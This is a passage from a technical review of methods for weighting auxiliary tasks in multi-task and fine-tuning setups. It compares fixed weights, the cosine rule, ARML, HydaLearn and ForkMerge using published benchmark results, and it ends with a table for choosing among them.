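A practitioner could therefore choose the weight without knowing how closely the tasks are related. The choice need not be precise, because any weight between 0.25 and 0.6 keeps at least 87% of the largest possible gain, so an adaptive method can add little. With two auxiliary tasks that are equally related to the end task but unrelated to each other, the best weight for each is still 0.41 and the gain doubles.

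Unequal label noise changes the best weight. If the noise in the auxiliary labels has $\delta$ times the standard deviation of the noise in the end task's labels, the best weight is

$$\beta^* = \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{\delta^2}} - 1$$

and any weight above $1/\delta^2$ does harm. With twice the noise, the best weight is 0.12 and the limit is 0.25, so the default of 0.41 would raise the error by up to 19%. With half the noise, the best weight is 1.24. In this model, then, it is more important to know how noisy the auxiliary labels are than how relevant the task is.

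The result also depends on the scale of the weights. If they must sum to one, the best auxiliary weight is at least one half, so 0.41 would not be a sensible default.

The model excludes the harmful tasks that make weighting necessary. Both tasks share the same ideal parameters, so the auxiliary task adds noise but never moves the optimum. Training also draws unlimited fresh examples, which rules out overfitting. The remaining error comes from noisy steps at a constant learning rate and is proportional to that rate. Halving the learning rate would halve the error, although training would take longer. The best auxiliary weight lowers the error by at most 17% when both tasks are equally noisy. Most fine-tuning runs already lower the learning rate towards the end.

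Auxiliary tasks can also help training reach the predicted error, a benefit these figures leave out. In a nonlinear version of the model, Milanesio and colleagues tried 900 combinations of target network and starting point. Training converged to the predicted error in 825 cases with an auxiliary weight of 0.41, compared with 457 without the auxiliary task. A pre-trained model already starts from a useful point, so this benefit may be smaller in fine-tuning.

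### Fixed weights against multi-task optimisers

Experiments on ordinary multi-task learning also favour fixed weights. Many specialised optimisers adjust each task's influence during training, such as PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the task gradients. Xin and colleagues compared five such methods with fixed weights on translation from English into two languages at once. For each language pair, they trained 54 models with fixed weights, covering nine mixtures and six learning rates, and plotted the best achievable trade-offs between the two languages. None of the specialised methods improved on these trade-offs, and in most runs their weights stayed nearly fixed.

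The pair most similar to auxiliary learning combined 41 million French examples with 610,000 Romanian ones. A simple search found that a fixed split of about 30:70 gave the best test results for both languages. The adaptive methods kept the weights nearly equal and did clearly worse. The weights mattered here because a model can overfit a small task.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised methods with an even simpler baseline, which adds up the losses with equal weights and uses ordinary protection against overfitting (weight decay, early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). No specialised method consistently beat this baseline on images of overlapping digits, CelebA, street scenes or up to 50 simulated robot tasks. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35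 times as long per epoch as equal weighting. With 50 robot tasks, equal weighting took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised methods needed more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly by limiting overfitting. When they removed the other protections against overfitting on CelebA, these methods began to overfit later than the plain sum. Adding weight decay to the plain sum had a similar effect. Learned task weights could also help by limiting overfitting, so a fair test also tunes weight decay and the stopping point for the baselines.

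The two studies differ on how much the choice of fixed weights matters. On street scenes, the loss for labelling pixels was about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive despite this difference, whereas most of the best models in Xin and colleagues' experiments were trained with less than 20% of the weight on the pixel task. A test of learned weights therefore needs equal weights as a baseline, but that baseline alone is not enough.

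Neither study tests auxiliary learning with harmful tasks. In both, every task was a goal, no task had deliberately corrupted labels, and no method used the validation loss of a single end task to evaluate its weights. Liao and colleagues' 2026 experiments with RoBERTa come closer, and uniform weights produced most of the gain there too, but the auxiliary text was broadly helpful. The sceptical results therefore strongly support including tuned fixed weights in every comparison, but they are weak evidence that learned weights can't filter out a bad dataset.

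A search over fixed weights can also remove a bad dataset if zero is one of the weights it tries. The search takes a lot of compute when there are many datasets and nobody knows which ones are bad, so learned weights can help most in that case.

### A comparison with harmful tasks

Jiang and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison on DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They used each style in turn as the end task, with the other five as auxiliary tasks. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the styles and the average over all six.

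| Method | Clip art | Paintings | Quick sketches | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End task alone | 77.6 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Equal weights | 78.0 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| Cosine rule | 74.6 | 67.6 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| OL-AUX | 68.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| ARML | 75.6 | 67.8 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| Auto-λ | 78.3 | 70.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| All tasks first, then end task alone | 78.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
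| ForkMerge | 79.9 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

On quick sketches, every method that adjusted loss weights scored at least 16 points lower than training without the auxiliary data. These methods included Auto-λ and OL-AUX, which both use meta-gradients, so the result is serious evidence against relying on learned weights to reject harmful tasks. But it comes from one dataset, and the developers of a competing method ran the comparison. A poor starting weight could also explain part of Auto-λ's drop, since the weight on its noise task stayed close to its initial value.

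The comparison also lacks a tuned fixed weight. A search that included zero could have matched the 73.0% on quick sketches, so ForkMerge's advantage over simple alternatives is smaller than its 22-point lead over equal weights.

Training on all the tasks and then fine-tuning on the end task alone came within a point of ForkMerge on average. This method needs no learned weights or validation gradient, so it should be a sixth baseline. However, in Dery and colleagues' text experiments, training on both tasks at once beat training on them one after the other.

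### The cosine rule

The cosine rule, also called cosine gating, drops an auxiliary gradient that opposes the end task's. It needs one gradient per task but no validation data. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* proves that, with a small enough learning rate, training still converges to a local minimum of the end task's training loss. The proof doesn't guarantee fast convergence or good performance on new data.

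In the paper's experiment on unrelated pairs of image classes, equal weighting did worse than single-task training throughout. The cosine rule eventually recovered single-task performance, but it only began to block the auxiliary task effectively at around step 15,000, long after many fine-tuning runs would have ended.

The cosine rule also prevented only part of the harm when the end task was to read upright handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to read rotated ones. With a rotation of 135 degrees, the error was 2.11% without the auxiliary task, 2.50% with equal weights and 2.37% with the cosine rule. At 45 degrees, the cosine rule had the lowest error of the three (2.10%), but the margin was well within the noise.

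Noisy gradients can also make the rule reject useful help. In a simulated grid world, the auxiliary loss trained a model to imitate a teacher. When the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than adding the two losses. The rule worked better when the teacher was useful only in some situations, reaching the score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the steps.

### ARML: matching the end task's gradient

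ARML, the method of Shi, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Task Reweighting for Minimum-data Learning*, starts from Bayesian statistics. A prior describes which parameters are plausible before the model has seen the end task's data, and a better prior reduces the amount of data needed. ARML treats the weighted auxiliary losses as a prior and tries to bring it close to the unknown ideal one. After several approximations, this amounts to choosing the weights that minimise

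$$\left\lVert g_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k g_k \right\rVert^2$$

where $g_0$ is the end task's training gradient and $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are the auxiliary gradients. Each weight moves in proportion to

$$g_i^\top \left(g_0 - \sum_k w_k g_k\right)$$

The first part of this product is an alignment score. The second part subtracts what the auxiliary tasks already contribute together, so two near-identical datasets don't both gain weight for the same information. ARML also adds random noise to the parameter updates while the weights are changing, so it compares gradients over a range of plausible parameters instead of at a single point.

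ARML computes one gradient per task until the weights settle, and it needs no validation set. In the main test, the end task was to classify CIFAR-10 images with 4,000 labels, and two auxiliary tasks used unlabelled images. The error was 15.67% with uniform weights, 15.03% with the cosine rule and 16.07% with OL-AUX. It was 13.76% with fixed weights chosen by grid search and 13.68% with ARML. ARML therefore saved compute by matching the grid search's accuracy in a single run.

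A few labelled examples can be enough to set the weights, but training on them may help more. Shi and colleagues trained on three styles of image, tested on a fourth, and had five labelled images per class from the fourth style. Using these only to set the weights raised average accuracy from 82.5% to 83.8%. Adding them to the training data instead gave 85.2%, and doing both gave 86.1%.

ARML cannot reduce the total weight on its auxiliary tasks, even when all of them are harmful. The weights are non-negative and always sum to $K$, so ARML can only shift weight from one task to another. If there is only one auxiliary task, its weight stays at 1 however harmful it is. This probably contributed to ARML's poor result on quick sketches, where all five auxiliary tasks came from very different styles.

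### HydaLearn: measuring the effect of trial updates

For each batch, HydaLearn makes one trial update per task, changing only the shared body and scaling the gradients to the same length. It sets the ratio of the task weights to the ratio of the resulting gains on an end-task metric, then makes the real update from the parameters as they were before the trials.

For a small step, the gain from a trial update is proportional to the cosine between the task's gradient and the metric's gradient, so trial updates are another way to estimate alignment. They don't require computing the metric's gradient, so HydaLearn can use AUC itself instead of a loss. However, the derivation that Verboven and colleagues give for the weight ratio is weak because it assumes that the two tasks align about equally well with the metric, when the trial updates are meant to measure how well each task aligns.

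Each step needs two trial updates and several evaluations of the metric on a set much larger than the batch. The published version handles only one auxiliary task. It beat a tuned fixed weight on hospital deaths and mortgage defaults, but both margins were smaller than the standard deviation of the fixed-weight results. The margin was larger on mortgage defaults, possibly because most mortgages never default, so many batches of 16 contain no defaults.

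Measuring the gains on training data instead of validation data lowered the mortgage AUC from 0.760 to 0.750 and left the hospital result unchanged. When Verboven and colleagues measured the gains on only a small part of the training data, they saw strong signs of overfitting.

### ForkMerge: training branches and merging them

ForkMerge replaces the one-step score with a trial that lasts many steps. It copies the current model into two branches and trains one on the end task alone and the other on the end task plus the auxiliary tasks. After a fixed number of steps, it merges their parameters, $\theta_{\text{end}}$ and $\theta_{\text{joint}}$:

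$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{end}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{joint}}$$

It picks the $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 with the best validation performance, then both branches continue from the merged model. For a single plain gradient step, merging is exactly the same as weighting the auxiliary loss by $\lambda$:

$$(1-\lambda)(\theta_t - \eta g_0) + \lambda\left(\theta_t - \eta(g_0+g_1)\right) = \theta_t - \eta(g_0 + \lambda g_1)$$

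Over many steps the two are no longer equal, but merging lets the method evaluate parameters it has actually reached. If the auxiliary data did harm, setting $\lambda = 0$ discards everything the joint branch learned from them. Of 30 pairs of DomainNet styles, 23 showed negative transfer with equal weights and none did with ForkMerge.

If all the auxiliary data form one task and its batches are the same size as the end task's, two branches need three gradients per step instead of two. Separate weights for $K$ auxiliary tasks need $K+1$ branches. ForkMerge can drop the least useful branches after the first merge. On DomainNet, the average improvement over training on the end task alone grew from 2.0% with two branches to 3.6% with six, so each additional branch contributed less.

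The method also needs more validation data than an alignment score does. Accuracy measured on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between values of $\lambda$ would be mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues used half of DomainNet's original test set for validation. Using validation loss instead of accuracy may reduce the noise, but 100 examples are probably still too few for frequent merges.

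The most useful comparison with a tuned fixed weight is on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where ForkMerge had an error of 13.1%, grid search 13.8% and Auto-λ 14.2%. The results on a large online shopping dataset are harder to trust because the rows for the cosine rule and another method have identical scores in every column.

For large language models, adapters keep the extra copies small. But averaging the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ separately does not average their product $BA$, so the merged model may differ from the intended one. Evaluating the merged adapter itself on the validation data ensures that $\lambda$ is chosen for the model that will be used.

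### Choosing a method

| Method | Good choice when | Extra computation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End task alone | There are plenty of correctly labelled end-task examples | None | Misses useful auxiliary data |
| Tuned fixed weight | There are few auxiliary tasks, or one shared weight is enough | One run per candidate | Cannot adapt during training |
| Leaving out tasks | A few datasets are suspect | One run per suspect dataset | Misses datasets that duplicate each other |
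| All tasks first, then end task alone | The auxiliary data are broad and the end task is small | One more training phase | Later training can erase what the model learned |
| Cosine rule | There are no validation data to spare and the gradients are not very noisy | One gradient per task | Reacts late to harm |
| ARML | Most auxiliary tasks help but overlap | One gradient per task until the weights settle | Cannot lower the total auxiliary weight |
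| HydaLearn | There is one auxiliary task and the metric has no gradient | Two trial updates and several evaluations per step | Overfits a small evaluation set |
| ForkMerge | Some tasks may be very harmful and validation data are plentiful | Two branches, or one more than the number of auxiliary tasks | Picks poor merges from noisy validation scores |
| Meta-gradient weights | There are many tasks of unknown quality and a small trusted validation set | One gradient per task plus a validation gradient | Short-sighted weights that may keep harmful tasks |
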